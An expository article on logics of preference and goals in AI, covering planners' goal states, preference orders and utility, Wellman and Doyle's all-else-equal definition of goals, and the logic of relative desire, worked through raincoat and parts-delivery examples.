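# Logics of preferences and goals in AI: compact representations of utility and modal logics of desire

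## Goals, preferences and utilities: the notions needed

Logics of preferences and goals are formal languages for stating what an agent wants and working out what follows. The subject lies between artificial intelligence and philosophical logic. Its basic notion, an ordering of possible outcomes from better to worse, comes from decision theory.

The logic of preferences and goals took shape within AI in the early 1990s, when a few computer scientists asked what it means for an artificial agent to have a goal. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, proposed that a goal is a condition the agent prefers to its opposite, other things being equal. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, extended the idea to comparisons between any two conditions. Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, built a different logic, based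 on what holds in the most preferred situations. Researchers in a separate tradition treat desire as an attitude alongside belief and intention, and give it its own symbol. The work of the 1990s began as a criticism of the goals that planning programs use, so this section discusses those goals first.

### The planner's goal

A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. In STRIPS, a framework Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971, a state is a collection of basic statements that hold. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which the action makes true or false. Researchers now mostly write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) illustrates PDDL with a truck in Paris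 that carries a package. The goal is to have the package in London, and one plan is to drive there and unload it.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a planning task as a set S of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the state each action leads to, a starting state, and a set G of goal states inside S. A plan is valid if the agent can perform each action in order and the last state is in G. Everything anyone wants from the plan has to be expressed through G, which only separates goal states from all other states.

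Planning goals have changed much less since 1971 than the solvers have. Corrêa and colleagues gave 360 planning tasks to several language models and three classical planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them and the best classical planner solved 234, while the much older GPT-3.5 solved none. Any valid plan counted as a success, which planning researchers call satisficing. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) deals with the step before planning, in which a language model translates a person's request into PDDL. The result is again a goal state for the planner to reach.

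Such a goal does not help an agent choose among plans that all reach it. Wellman and Doyle take the "hungry monkey" of older planning research, whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which it has them can differ in how long it took, how good the bananas are, and whether it slipped on a peel along the way. Some outcomes with bananas are worse for the monkey than some without, but if the goal is the measure of success, a monkey that chose one of these worse outcomes would still count as successful. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues add a tie-breaker by giving shorter valid plans higher scores. But the designers of the scoring chose this preference for short plans, and nothing in G supports it.

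A goal also gives no help when no plan can achieve it. In Boutilier's example, an agent is ordered to have parts A and B at location L by 5pm. If it cannot find B, or cannot reach L in time, every state it can bring about lies outside the goal set, and delivering A alone at 5:05 counts the same as doing nothing. A person would bring A as soon as possible, bring substitute parts C and D, or wait until next week, depending on what the customer cares about. In the benchmark of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the only correct response to an impossible task is to declare it unsolvable. The language models did so in under 10% of episodes, but even a program that always did so would not deliver A when B is unavailable.

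Designers of planners knew about this, and many added heuristic evaluation functions, numerical scores that steer the search towards better-looking states. Wellman and Doyle object that these scores had no agreed meaning, so nobody could check whether they were the right ones. They want to keep goals, but as a convenient approximation of a richer underlying notion. A goal directs the search to a few features of the world, and the program can tell whether it may stop by testing the state it has reached. A planner's goal also carries a commitment to pursue it, which their account deliberately leaves aside.

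### Outcomes, preference orders and utility functions

An *outcome* is one complete way things could turn out. When a finite list of basic statements describes the situation, an outcome makes each statement true or false. Logicians also call outcomes models or possible worlds. A *proposition* is the set of outcomes in which a given sentence is true. For example, the proposition "Part A is at L" contains every outcome in which A is at L, regardless of what happens to B.

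A *preference order* ranks outcomes by the relation "at least as good as". The relation must be reflexive (every outcome is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). One outcome is strictly better than another if it is at least as good and the reverse does not hold. If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent between them. Wellman and Doyle, like Boutilier, also require the order to be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, at least one is at least as good as the other. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman drop this requirement, which allows for a customer who cannot say whether the right parts a week late are better or worse than substitutes on time.

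With a ranking of outcomes, the delivery agent can still choose what to do when it cannot achieve its goal. Suppose the customer most prefers to receive A and B by 5pm, then C and D by 5pm, then A and B next week, and least prefers no delivery. If B is missing today, the agent cannot achieve the first outcome, so it tries for the second. If each plan leads to exactly one outcome, the ranking of outcomes also ranks the plans, because one plan is at least as good as another when its outcome is at least as good.

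The old kind of goal is a special case, an order with two levels in which all goal states tie at the top and all other states tie at the bottom. Wellman and Doyle reject this reading. It leaves out the differences among the outcomes in which the monkey gets the banana, and it doesn't cover an agent that must trade one goal off against another.

A *utility function* u assigns a number to each outcome. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, require that u(ω) ≥ u(ω′) exactly when outcome ω is at least as good as outcome ω′. Only the order of the numbers matters, so any transformation that preserves their order yields an equally good utility function. The customer's four levels could be numbered 3, 2, 1, 0 or 100, 99, 5, −40. An incomplete order has no utility function in this exact sense, because any two numbers can be compared but some of the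 outcomes cannot.

The sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes matter when outcomes are uncertain. An agent choosing between a guaranteed second-best outcome and a gamble on the best one needs to know how much better the best is. Decision analysts find this out by asking people which lotteries over outcomes they would accept in exchange for a given guaranteed outcome.

### How many outcomes there are

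With n logically independent yes-or-no statements there are 2^n outcomes, because each new statement splits every existing outcome into one where it is true and one where it is false. Ten statements give 1,024 outcomes, and even a small description with twenty statements gives 1,048,576. Boutilier points out that fixing numerical utilities takes at least as many questions as there are outcomes, even in the best case. At one question a second, twenty statements would keep a user busy for about twelve days without a break.

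Doyle and Wellman treat a complete preference order as an ideal that a planning system cannot hope to contain, since the set of outcomes is "combinatorially large or infinite" and the relevant preferences change from one problem to the next. A machine could learn the preferences, but Boutilier remarks that people do not want to sit through hundreds or thousands of learning trials before an agent does anything useful. They would rather tell it a few things. The preferences people can state briefly are general, such as that punctual deliveries are better than late ones or that coffee is better than tea. Each of these statements covers a great many outcomes, so a list of them can serve as a *compact representation*, a description of the order much shorter than a list of all outcomes. However, the statements compare sentences rather than the outcomes that the order ranks.

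### The raincoat and the rain

One small example is enough to make the difficulty visible. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman use two independent statements:

- p: "I wear a raincoat"
- q: "I stand in the rain"

Two statements give four outcomes. (Wellman and Doyle's version adds "My dog has no fleas", which makes eight.) The agent has three preferences, each of them all else equal, which means that it compares only outcomes that agree on everything else:

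1. It prefers not-q to q.
2. Given q, it prefers p to not-p.
3. Given not-q, it prefers not-p to p.

In plain terms, it would rather be out of the rain, it wants the coat if it is in the rain, and otherwise it finds the coat a nuisance. Take each preference as strict. By preference 3, dry without a coat is better than dry with a coat. Preference 1, applied to the two outcomes in which the agent wears the coat, makes dry with a coat better than in the rain with a coat. By preference 2, in the rain with a coat is better than in the rain without one. These comparisons form a chain, and transitivity supplies the rest:

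| Place | Outcome | p | q | A utility function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | dry, no coat | false | false | 3 |
| 2 | dry, with coat | true | false | 2 |
| 3 | in the rain, with coat | true | true | 1 |
| 4 (worst) | in the rain, no coat | false | true | 0 |

No other ranking fits the three preferences. Preference 1 also applies to the two outcomes without a coat, but their order (place 1 over place 4) already follows from the chain.

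### Sentences, statements about sentences, and modal operators

Propositional logic builds sentences from basic statements using *not* (¬), *and* (∧), *or* (∨) and *if–then* (→). Whether p ∧ ¬q is true in an outcome depends only on that outcome. A *modal operator* is a symbol that also turns a sentence into a new one, but whether the new sentence is true in one world depends on what holds in other worlds.

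Boutilier's logic has two such operators. The first is written □, and □a is true at a world w exactly when a is true at every world at least as preferred as w. Let w be the second-ranked world in the table, dry with a coat. The worlds at least as good as w are w itself and dry without a coat. The agent is out of the rain in both, so □¬q is true at w. It has no coat on in the better of the two, so □p is false at w. At the third-ranked world, in the rain with a coat, □¬q is false because q is true there and every world is at least as good as itself. The second operator covers all the worlds less preferred than w. Because Boutilier's order is complete, the two operators together cover every world and can express that something is true everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) presents a closely related system with a diamond in place of the box. The diamond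 sentence is true at w when a is true in at least one world that is at least as good as w.

Since □ belongs to the language, □p is a sentence, and so are ¬□p and □(q → □p). Some other symbols in this literature, such as ⊨, look like connectives but are not. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman write p → q for a sentence, which in the raincoat example is true in three outcomes and false in one, dry with a coat. They write p ⊨ q for the claim that every outcome in which p is true is also one in which q is true. This claim is about the two sentences, so its truth does not vary between outcomes, and in the raincoat example it is false. Logicians call the language they are studying the object language and the language they use to talk about it the metalanguage. In a Latin grammar written in English, Latin is the object language and English is the metalanguage.

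Doyle, Shoham and Wellman chose to express preference, written p ≥ q, in the metalanguage. One can say in English that p ≥ q fails, but their formal language has no sentence ¬(p ≥ q), and one preference cannot contain another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sören Halldén had made "better" a connective in the formal language in 1957, and in one of his two systems one comparison could contain another. Georg Henrik von Wright kept the connective in 1963 but ruled out such nesting.

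### From outcomes to sentences

Wherever the preference symbol appears, its meaning has to come from the ranking of outcomes, and a sentence usually corresponds to several outcomes. This raises what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the lifting problem, which is how to extend a relation between single worlds to sets of worlds.

The outcomes with ¬q (no rain) hold places 1 and 2 and those with q hold places 3 and 4, so it seems that any sensible method will rank ¬q above q. For the coat, the result depends on the method, because the outcomes with p hold places 2 and 3 and those with ¬p hold places 1 and 4. If every outcome on one side had to be at least as good as every outcome on the other, neither p nor ¬p would be preferred. Comparing the best outcome of each favours going without the coat, and comparing the worst of each favours wearing it. Comparing outcomes with the same weather favours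 wearing the coat in the rain and going without it in the dry. Even a complete and undisputed ranking of outcomes therefore doesn't settle what it means to prefer one sentence to another, or to desire that a sentence be true.

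## When a proposition is a goal: Wellman and Doyle's all-else-equal definition

The hungry monkey is a counterexample to reading a goal as a preference order with only two levels, because it likes some outcomes with bananas much better than others. Two levels are also too few for chess, even though a player either wins or doesn't. Wellman and Doyle point out that a chess program has to compare positions in the middle of a game, where the suitable measure is the probability of winning. Draws and the game's place in a longer match also matter.

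A weaker definition requires only that every outcome with the goal be at least as good as every outcome without it. The monkey breaks this rule whenever it would rather go hungry than fall. The rule causes a worse problem when an agent has two goals, as Doyle and Wellman illustrate with jobs. Suppose every high-paying job is at least as good as every low-paying one, and every job with short hours is at least as good as every job with long hours. The pay goal makes a high-paying job with long hours at least as good as a low-paying job with short hours, and the hours goal implies the reverse. The agent must therefore be indifferent between the two jobs and cannot prefer the high-paying one. Doyle (1994) applies this result to planners in *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities*, noting that an agent with six independent goals could not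 prefer achieving five of them to achieving four.

Peter Haddawy and Steve Hanks suggested in 1990 limiting how much utility can vary among the outcomes that satisfy a goal, and likewise among those that don't. Wellman and Doyle reply that when the agent has several objectives, differences in the other objectives can make utility vary by more than any limit fixed in advance.

### Attributes and the definition of a goal

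Wellman and Doyle's solution is to compare two outcomes only when the outcomes agree on everything except the goal. To make "everything except" precise, they describe outcomes by attributes. A *framing* is a one-to-one function φ from the set of outcomes Ω into a product of attribute sets A₁ × … × Aₙ. It gives each outcome its own code, which is a list of attribute values. An attribute may have two values or many, so the number of minutes the monkey spends searching can be an attribute. The framing is *exact* if every possible code belongs to some outcome. The attributes p ("I wear a raincoat") and q ("I stand in the rain") give four possible codes, one for each of the four raincoat outcomes, so they form an exact framing.

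To test a proposition γ, one takes a framing ⟨α, β⟩ in which α records whether γ is true and β, the residual, records all the other attributes. Then γ is a *goal* in that framing if, for every residual value b,

(γ, b) is at least as good as (¬γ, b), whenever both codes belong to outcomes.

It is a *strict goal* if, in addition, ¬γ is not a goal, which means that at least one of these comparisons is strict.

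The raincoat ranking, from best to worst, was dry without a coat, dry with one, in the rain with one, and in the rain without one. With the coat held fixed, the agent prefers dry weather to rain, both with a coat (place 2 over place 3) and without one (place 1 over place 4), so ¬q is a strict goal. With the weather held fixed, the agent prefers to wear the coat in the rain (place 3 over place 4) and to go without it in the dry (place 1 over place 2), so neither p nor ¬p is a goal. This seems right for an agent that has no settled wish about coats apart from the weather.

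Under this definition, an agent can be indifferent to a goal in some circumstances, but it can never prefer the goal's opposite, all else equal. Having bananas can be the monkey's goal even if bananas with a fall are worse than no bananas and no fall, because the definition doesn't compare those two outcomes. An agent therefore can't infer from its goals alone that achieving them will raise its expected utility. If the bananas hang from a weak branch, for example, fetching them makes a fall more likely.

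The definition is close to what decision analysts call *preferential independence*, the condition that an agent's preferences over the values of one attribute do not depend on the values of the others. The usual version is a little more demanding than the goal definition, because an agent that strictly prefers γ in one context must strictly prefer it in all contexts. Doyle and Wellman point out that for attributes with only two values, preferential independence coincides with utility independence, which is generally stronger and also covers preferences among lotteries. With two values, the better lottery is the one with the higher chance of the better value, so the order of the values determines the agent's preferences among lotteries.

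### The same proposition under another description

Whether wearing the raincoat is a goal depends on the choice of attributes. Wellman and Doyle show this by replacing q with two compound attributes, p ∧ ¬q (dry with a coat on) and ¬p ∧ ¬q (dry without one). They also include r, "My dog has no fleas", discussed below.

| Outcome | p | p ∧ ¬q | ¬p ∧ ¬q |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry, no coat | false | false | true |
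| dry, with coat | true | true | false |
| in the rain, with coat | true | false | false |
| in the rain, no coat | false | false | false |

The four codes are all different, so this is a framing, but it is not exact because three yes-or-no attributes allow eight codes. To test p, we hold the last two columns fixed. Each dry outcome has a combination of values in those columns that no other outcome shares, so we have nothing to compare it with. Only the two rainy outcomes agree in both columns, and the agent prefers the one with the coat. So p has become a strict goal, although the agent's ranking has not changed. Adding r splits each row in two, so we make the same comparison twice, once for a dog with fleas and once for a dog without.

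Wellman and Doyle call a framing *redundant* if one attribute's value always follows from the values of the others. This framing is not redundant, because none of its three attributes always follows from the other two. A framing that listed both "has bananas" and "number of bananas" would be. The monkey cannot go from having bananas to having none while the number stays the same, so there would be no outcomes to compare, and both "has bananas" and its opposite would count as goals because there could be no counterexample to either.

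Mirroring the table's framing gives the opposite result just as easily. With the attributes p, p ∧ q and ¬p ∧ q, only the two dry outcomes can be compared, and ¬p becomes a strict goal.

Two propositions describe how much goals can vary between framings. Proposition 1 concerns two framings, φ and φ′, that share the attribute for γ. φ *subsumes* φ′ if any two outcomes with the same residual in φ′ also have the same residual in φ. The residual of φ′ therefore draws finer distinctions and permits fewer comparisons. If γ is a goal in φ, it is also a goal in φ′, because removing comparisons cannot create a counterexample. If γ is a strict goal in φ′, ¬γ is not a goal in φ, because the strict comparison favouring γ is still available there.

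Proposition 2 covers cases like the coat. If there is a framing in which neither γ nor ¬γ is a strict goal, then either the agent is indifferent about γ in every framing, or there are two non-redundant framings, one in which γ is a strict goal and one in which ¬γ is.

Wellman and Doyle go too far when they add that an exact framing subsumes all other framings, so that a goal in an exact framing is a goal in every framing. Designers therefore can't rely on an exact framing to find goals that hold in every framing. The raincoat outcomes have a second exact framing, with the attributes q and m, where m is "my coat suits the weather" (a coat in the rain, or no coat in the dry). If m stays fixed while the weather changes, the coat has to change as well. Suppose a different agent likes its coat so much that it ranks the outcomes, from best to worst: dry with a coat, in the rain with a coat, dry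 without one, in the rain without one. With attributes q and p, ¬q is a goal for this agent. With q and m, ¬q is not a goal, because one of the comparisons is between being dry without a coat and being in the rain with one, and the agent prefers the second.

The problem is general. Take any outcome with γ and any outcome without it. If a framing gives these two the same residual and every other outcome a residual of its own, they are the only comparable pair. A proposition is therefore a goal in every framing only if each outcome in it is at least as good as each outcome outside it. The same requirement forced indifference between the two jobs. In the original raincoat ranking, ¬q passes this test because it holds in places 1 and 2 and fails in places 3 and 4. Once the dog is included, ¬q fails the test for an agent that minds fleas more than rain.

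The main objection to the 1991 definition is its dependence on description. The problem is somewhat worse than Wellman and Doyle suggest, because choosing an exact framing does not remove it. Holding m fixed seems perverse, since few people would say that all else has stayed equal if the agent takes off its coat when the rain stops. But the definition provides no way to distinguish sensible attributes from perverse ones, so whoever writes down the framing has to make that judgement.

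### Repairing a goal that fails

When a proposition such as p fails to be a goal, a designer can still try to capture the preference behind it, for example by putting the condition into the goal. "I wear a raincoat" becomes ¬q ∨ p, "either I am out of the rain or I have my coat on". Wellman and Doyle give a framing in which this is a goal, with the attributes ¬q ∨ p, ¬p ∨ q, q and r. The deciding comparison is between the two rainy outcomes, as it was when p became a goal. But the qualified goal depends less on the framing than p does. Leaving the dog aside, ¬q ∨ p is false only in the worst of the four outcomes, so no framing can produce a comparison against it.

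Another method, for which they cite the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, is to look for a more fundamental goal. The agent wants a coat in the rain because it wants to be dry, and a planner with the goal "I am dry" can work out when a coat would help if it knows what rain and coats do. This goal covers only part of the agent's preferences, since the agent also finds the coat a nuisance on a fine day, when it would be dry either way.

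The designer can also leave p as it is and make the goal conditional. p is then a goal in an exact framing of only the outcomes in which q is true. CP-nets, a later preference language, consist entirely of such conditional statements.

### From goals back to preferences

A planner usually faces the opposite problem, where it has a list of goals and must work out which outcomes they make better than others. Wellman and Doyle take a set Γ of goals and a framing with one attribute for each goal, plus a residual for everything else. An outcome ω is *goal-preferred* to ω′ if the two have the same residual and ω satisfies every goal that ω′ satisfies. Like "at least as good as", this relation allows ties.

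Let the goals be ¬q (out of the rain) and r (no fleas), with the coat as the residual. Among the four outcomes in which the agent wears its coat, dry without fleas ranks first and rain with fleas ranks last. Dry with fleas and rain without fleas both lie between them, but the goals do not rank these two against each other, because each satisfies a goal that the other fails. The four outcomes without a coat have the same diamond-shaped order. No outcome with a coat is ranked against any outcome without one, since their residuals differ. The two goals therefore rank only 10 of the 28 pairs among the eight outcomes.

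By Proposition 3, this partial ranking is exactly what the goals imply. If the framing is exact, ω is goal-preferred to ω′ just when every complete preference order in which all the members of Γ are goals ranks ω at least as high as ω′. Agents with the same goals can therefore disagree only about pairs the goals leave unranked. For example, an agent that hates rain and an agent that hates fleas may both have ¬q and r as goals but order the two middle outcomes differently. Similarly, one agent may put all the coat outcomes at the top while another puts them all at the bottom. The result also holds for an inexact framing if one first adds imaginary outcomes for the unused codes.

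If each plan leads to exactly one outcome, goal preference ranks plans as well. One plan is at least as good as another if it achieves every goal that the other achieves and leaves the residual the same. In practice, two plans will nearly always differ in time, fuel or something else outside the list of goals, and then the goals don't determine which is better. Wellman and Doyle regard this incompleteness as a formal proof that goals alone are not an adequate basis for rational action. To get a unique choice, a designer must also specify how much the agent cares about competing goals and how the goals interact. Some earlier researchers had done so by giving every goal a fixed amount of utility. This is consistent with the definition, but Wellman and Doyle think it assumes far more regularity than people intend when they state their goals.

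### What counts as equal

The 1991 definition uses a list of attributes to say when all else is equal. In 1994 Doyle and Wellman replaced the list with a *contextual equivalence*, a function η that assigns to each set of propositions an equivalence relation on outcomes. Two outcomes are equivalent when they are the same apart from those propositions. A proposition p is then a goal if ω is at least as good as ω′ whenever p is true in ω, p is false in ω′, and the two outcomes are equivalent under η({p, ¬p}). Holding all the other attributes fixed gives one such relation. Doyle and Wellman look for the conditions under which an equivalence corresponds to a list of attributes, but they also allow relations that don't come from any list.

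An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why this freedom is useful. A man prefers red wine to white, all else equal, but not when the red is poisoned and the white is safe. To capture the preference he intends, the equivalence relation must never match a poisoned glass with a safe one. One can require that without first listing every attribute of wine.

Doyle and Wellman apply the construction to any comparison between classes, not only preferences. One example is "Danes are taller than Sicilians", which a knitwear manufacturer can use to plan its shipments even though many Sicilians are taller than many Danes. Doyle and Wellman also apply the construction to comparisons between two arbitrary propositions, following the logic of relative desire.

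Doyle and Wellman separate what counts as equal from which outcomes are possible. A goal can hold within a restricted set of outcomes r without any change to the equivalence relation. With the ordinary equivalence for the raincoat, p is a strict goal among the rainy outcomes and ¬p is a strict goal among the dry ones. These results no longer require the peculiar compound attributes, and the difference between them comes from a plain fact about the agent's situation, such as its knowing that it is raining. Doyle and Wellman prove that whenever p is not a goal, ¬p is a strict goal under some restriction.

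Keeping the equivalence fixed also guarantees that a goal over all outcomes remains a goal under every restriction of those outcomes, which exact framings could not guarantee. The goal may stop being strict if the restriction removes the only outcomes between which the preference was strict.

All-else-equal preferences can still fail to imply an obvious ranking when there are too few possible outcomes. Doyle and Wellman imagine five people: tall and thin, tall and trim, medium and thin, medium and trim, and short and fat. Suppose that taller is better and thinner is better, each all else equal. The short, fat person should rank last because he is both the shortest and the fattest, but these two preferences don't rank him against anyone, because nobody else shares his height or his weight. If a short, trim person were added, even a fictitious one, tall and trim would be preferred to short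 and trim, and short and trim to short and fat, so tall and trim would be preferred to short and fat by transitivity.

Someone still has to choose the equivalence relation, and a perverse choice will give perverse goals, just as a perverse framing did. The general definition alone also supports few inferences. Doyle and Wellman recover more, including some rules for combining goals, by requiring the equivalence relation to behave much as separate attributes would. In 2009, Johan van Benthem, Patrick Girard and Olivier Roy took a different approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they attach a set of formulas Γ to the preference operator and treat two worlds as equal when the same formulas in Γ are true in both. Anyone who states a preference therefore also states, in the same formal language, what has to stay equal.

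## The logic of relative desire of Doyle, Shoham and Wellman

Wellman and Doyle's definition compares a proposition only with its negation. An agent may also need to compare two different propositions, such as getting a complete delivery and getting one on time. Doyle and colleagues extended the definition to any two propositions and worked out what follows from such comparisons. Several of their theorems concern what planners routinely do with goals, such as splitting one goal into two.

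### Absolute desires leave no room for tradeoffs

Doyle and colleagues begin with a reading of desire that omits "all else equal". On this reading, p is an *absolute desire* if every outcome with p is at least as good as every outcome without it. The two jobs in the previous section illustrate the problem with this reading, which Doyle and colleagues state in general in a theorem they call "no tradeoffs".

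Suppose p and q are both absolute desires and are independent, so that all four combinations are possible. Let x be any outcome with p but without q, and y any outcome with q but without p. As with the two jobs, each must be at least as good as the other, x because it has p and y because it has q. By transitivity, all outcomes that satisfy exactly one of the two desires are then equally good. With more than two desires, there are still only three levels, for outcomes that satisfy all the desires, some of them, or none.

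The theorem also constrains preferences about matters that the desires don't mention. Suppose the raincoat agent had absolute desires to be out of the rain and to have a dog without fleas. Being dry with a flea-ridden dog is a partial success whether or not the agent wears its coat, so the agent would have to be indifferent about the coat. But the raincoat agent strictly prefers to go without its coat when dry, so no agent with its preferences can have both absolute desires.

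### Support, modification and relative desire

To compare sentences all else equal, one needs to know what "else" covers. Doyle and colleagues start from a fixed stock of basic statements, or *atoms*. The *support* of a sentence is the smallest set of atoms whose truth values determine whether the sentence is true. The sentence (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q) contains q, but its truth depends only on p, so its support is {p}. A tautology such as p ∨ ¬p has empty support. Logically equivalent sentences have the same support, so replacing a sentence with an equivalent one never changes what the agent desires.

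The *modifications* of an outcome m by p, written m[p], are the outcomes that make p true and agree with m on every atom outside the support of p. If m is "dry, no coat", p is "with coat" and q is "wet", then m[p] contains one outcome, "dry, with coat". The set m[p ∨ q] contains the other three outcomes, because both atoms may vary and only m makes p ∨ q false.

Now p ≥ q, read "p over q", holds if for every outcome m,

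every member of m[p ∧ ¬q] is at least as good as every member of m[¬p ∧ q].

The strict version, p > q, holds if p ≥ q holds and q ≥ p does not. A sentence p is a *desire*, written desire(p), if p ≥ ¬p, and a *strict desire* if p > ¬p.

The definition compares outcomes where p holds but q does not with outcomes where q holds but p does not. Doyle and Wellman explain that if p holds in both outcomes, the only relevant difference between them is whether q holds, so comparing them does not compare p with q.

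The raincoat ranking, from best to worst, was (1) dry without a coat, (2) dry with one, (3) in the rain with one, and (4) in the rain without one. The table shows the result of applying the definition to this ranking.

| Comparison | Places compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ¬q over q | 2 with 3, and 1 with 4 | holds strictly |
| p over ¬p | 3 with 4, and 2 with 1 | fails on the second pair |
| ¬p over p | 4 with 3, and 1 with 2 | fails on the first pair |
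| p over ¬p, given q | 3 with 4 | holds strictly |
| p over q | 2 with 4 | holds strictly |

The first four verdicts match those for the framing with attributes p and q, because the atoms now serve as the attributes. An odd choice of atoms will therefore produce odd desires. The last row is new, and in it the agent prefers wearing a coat to standing in the rain.

### Which inferences hold

The simplest rule is *contraposition*, by which p ≥ q implies ¬q ≥ ¬p. An outcome with ¬q but without ¬p is one with p but without q, so both statements compare the same outcomes. For example, an agent that prefers wearing a coat to standing in the rain also prefers not standing in the rain to not wearing a coat.

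*Refinement* adds the same condition to both sides of a preference. If p ≥ q, then p ∧ s ≥ q ∧ s, where s is a conjunction of literals (atoms or negated atoms) that shares no atom with p or q. There is only one way to make such an s true without changing anything else, so p ∧ s ≥ q ∧ s requires only comparisons that p ≥ q already covers. The rule fails if s is something like "I take the bus or the train", which can be true in several ways. One would then have to compare p with a bus journey against q with a train journey, and a preference between bus and train could reverse the result.

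Transitivity holds for literals. Let a, b and c be three different atoms with a ≥ b and b ≥ c. To show a ≥ c, we must get from an outcome with a but not c to one that has c but not a, is no better, and has b back at its original value.

- If b is true, swap b for c, then a for b. By b ≥ c, (a, b, not c) is at least as good as (a, not b, c), and by a ≥ b this is at least as good as (not a, b, c).
- If b is false, swap a for b, then b for c. By a ≥ b, (a, not b, not c) is at least as good as (not a, b, not c), and by b ≥ c this is at least as good as (not a, not b, c).

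Transitivity fails for sentences in general. Suppose p implies p′. No outcome has p without p′, so there is nothing to compare, and both p ≥ p′ and p′ ≥ p hold vacuously. Every sentence implies any tautology, written "true", so the raincoat agent has q ≥ true and true ≥ ¬q. If the relation were transitive, it would follow that q ≥ ¬q, and the agent would prefer standing in the rain to staying out of it.

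Doyle and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind themselves, but it also conflicts with their transitivity theorem as stated. They allow the middle sentence to be complex, provided that the three sentences share no atoms, and "true" meets this condition because it has no atoms. However, their proof uses outcomes in which the middle sentence is false, and there are no such outcomes when that sentence is "true". The theorem therefore needs the further condition that the middle sentence can be either true or false.

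Transitivity can also fail when the middle sentence meets that condition but shares atoms with the others. Doyle and colleagues mention the chain p ≥ (p ∨ r) ∧ q ≥ r, with p, q and r as atoms. To conclude p ≥ r, we would have to compare p with r while q stays false. Both links compare outcomes that differ in q, and no combination of them yields that comparison. *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) traces the failure to the same cause in an earlier logic of preference. Transitivity holds there if every comparison keeps the same facts constant and the middle sentence is true somewhere, but it can fail if each comparison keeps different facts constant.

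### Desiring the true and the false

Tautologies and contradictions are desires for the same vacuous reason. Doyle and colleagues leave open whether any reasonable definition can avoid this.

The result does little harm for single desires, because the weak notion of desire includes indifference. If an agent doesn't care whether the number of stars is even, for example, it weakly desires both that the number is even and that it isn't. "True" and "false" are also cases of indifference, and neither is a strict desire. The result is harmful for comparisons between sentences, because a program that chained them mechanically could use "true" as a link and conclude anything.

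One could require that p ≥ q hold only if there is at least one pair of outcomes to compare. This would block the chain through "true" and remove both trivial desires. But no outcome has p without p, so p ≥ p would fail as well, and one would have to restore it with a separate rule. That seems a minor drawback in a program, though it makes the definition less tidy. Van Benthem and colleagues doubt that it is clear what preferring a contradiction would mean in any case.

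### What a set of desires implies

Suppose an agent has several desires with disjoint supports, meaning that no two of them depend on the same atom. If an outcome is changed so that it stops satisfying some of these desires, and only the atoms those desires depend on change, Theorem 17 of Doyle and colleagues implies that the original outcome is at least as good as the new one. The proof changes the outcome one desire at a time. Each step changes only the atoms of one desire, and that desire guarantees that the outcome doesn't improve. The result follows because preference between outcomes is transitive.

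The second half of the theorem covers pairs of outcomes in which neither comes from the other by spoiling. The desires don't determine the order of such a pair, since some preference order with these desires ranks one outcome strictly higher and another ranks them the other way round. Wellman and Doyle's Proposition 3 is the corresponding result for sets of goals.

The original wording is slightly imprecise in both halves. The first half requires the starting outcome to satisfy the desires being spoiled. Suppose a customer desires to receive both A and B, and currently has neither. Receiving B alone still leaves the desire unsatisfied, and the desire doesn't imply that having neither part is at least as good as having B. In the second half, Doyle and colleagues exclude spoiling in one direction only. If m is a spoiled version of m′, no preference order with these desires can rank m strictly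 above m′.

An agent with six independent desires can prefer achieving five of them to achieving only four of those five. Absolute desires would rule out this preference. Whether the agent prefers achieving those five to achieving four that include the sixth depends on further preferences.

The relation p ≥ q can supply some of the missing comparisons. In the previous section, the outcomes fell into two groups of four, one with a coat and one without. The goals of being out of the rain and having a dog without fleas ranked every pair within each group except dry with fleas and rain without fleas. Adding ¬q ≥ r, "no rain over no fleas", ranks dry with fleas at least as high as rain without fleas. All four outcomes in each group are now ranked, though the agent still can't compare outcomes with a coat to outcomes without one.

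### Joining goals and splitting them

Many planners build new goals by joining old ones with "and" or "or", and break compound goals into subgoals. Doyle and colleagues ask whether these operations produce real desires when applied to real desires.

Two desires can safely be joined with "and" if each is a conjunction of literals and they share no atoms. There is then only one way to make both true while leaving the other atoms unchanged. Every competing outcome makes at least one of them false, so by Theorem 17 none is better.

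Doyle and colleagues claim that the disjunction of any two desires with disjoint supports is also a desire, but this is too general. Suppose a delivery agent assigns value 1 to having a charged battery, 10 to delivering both parts A and B, 5 to delivering B alone, and 0 to delivering A alone. Having a charged battery and delivering both parts are each desires, but their disjunction is not. It is true when the battery is charged and only A is delivered, which is worth 1, but false when the battery is empty and only B is delivered, which is worth 5. The proof applies Theorem 17 to an outcome that doesn't satisfy both desires. The result does hold when each desire can be false in only one way, as with literals.

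Wellman and Doyle's Proposition 4, about joining goals, looks stronger because only one of the two propositions needs to be a goal. If γ is a goal, then for any γ′ the conjunction γ ∧ γ′ is a goal in a framing that also lists ¬γ ∧ ¬γ′, γ′ and the residual attributes. But γ′ has to stay fixed when the conjunction changes in this framing, so the only comparisons left are between γ and ¬γ with γ′ true, and γ is already preferred in these. The same argument works for γ ∨ γ′, with γ′ false.

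The result is weaker than it looks, because "I am dry and my dog has fleas" becomes a goal in such a framing even for an agent that hates fleas. It is not a goal under relative desire, because both atoms may vary and the agent prefers to be dry with a flea-free dog. Wellman and Doyle acknowledge that two propositions can be goals in an exact framing while their conjunction is not a goal in another.

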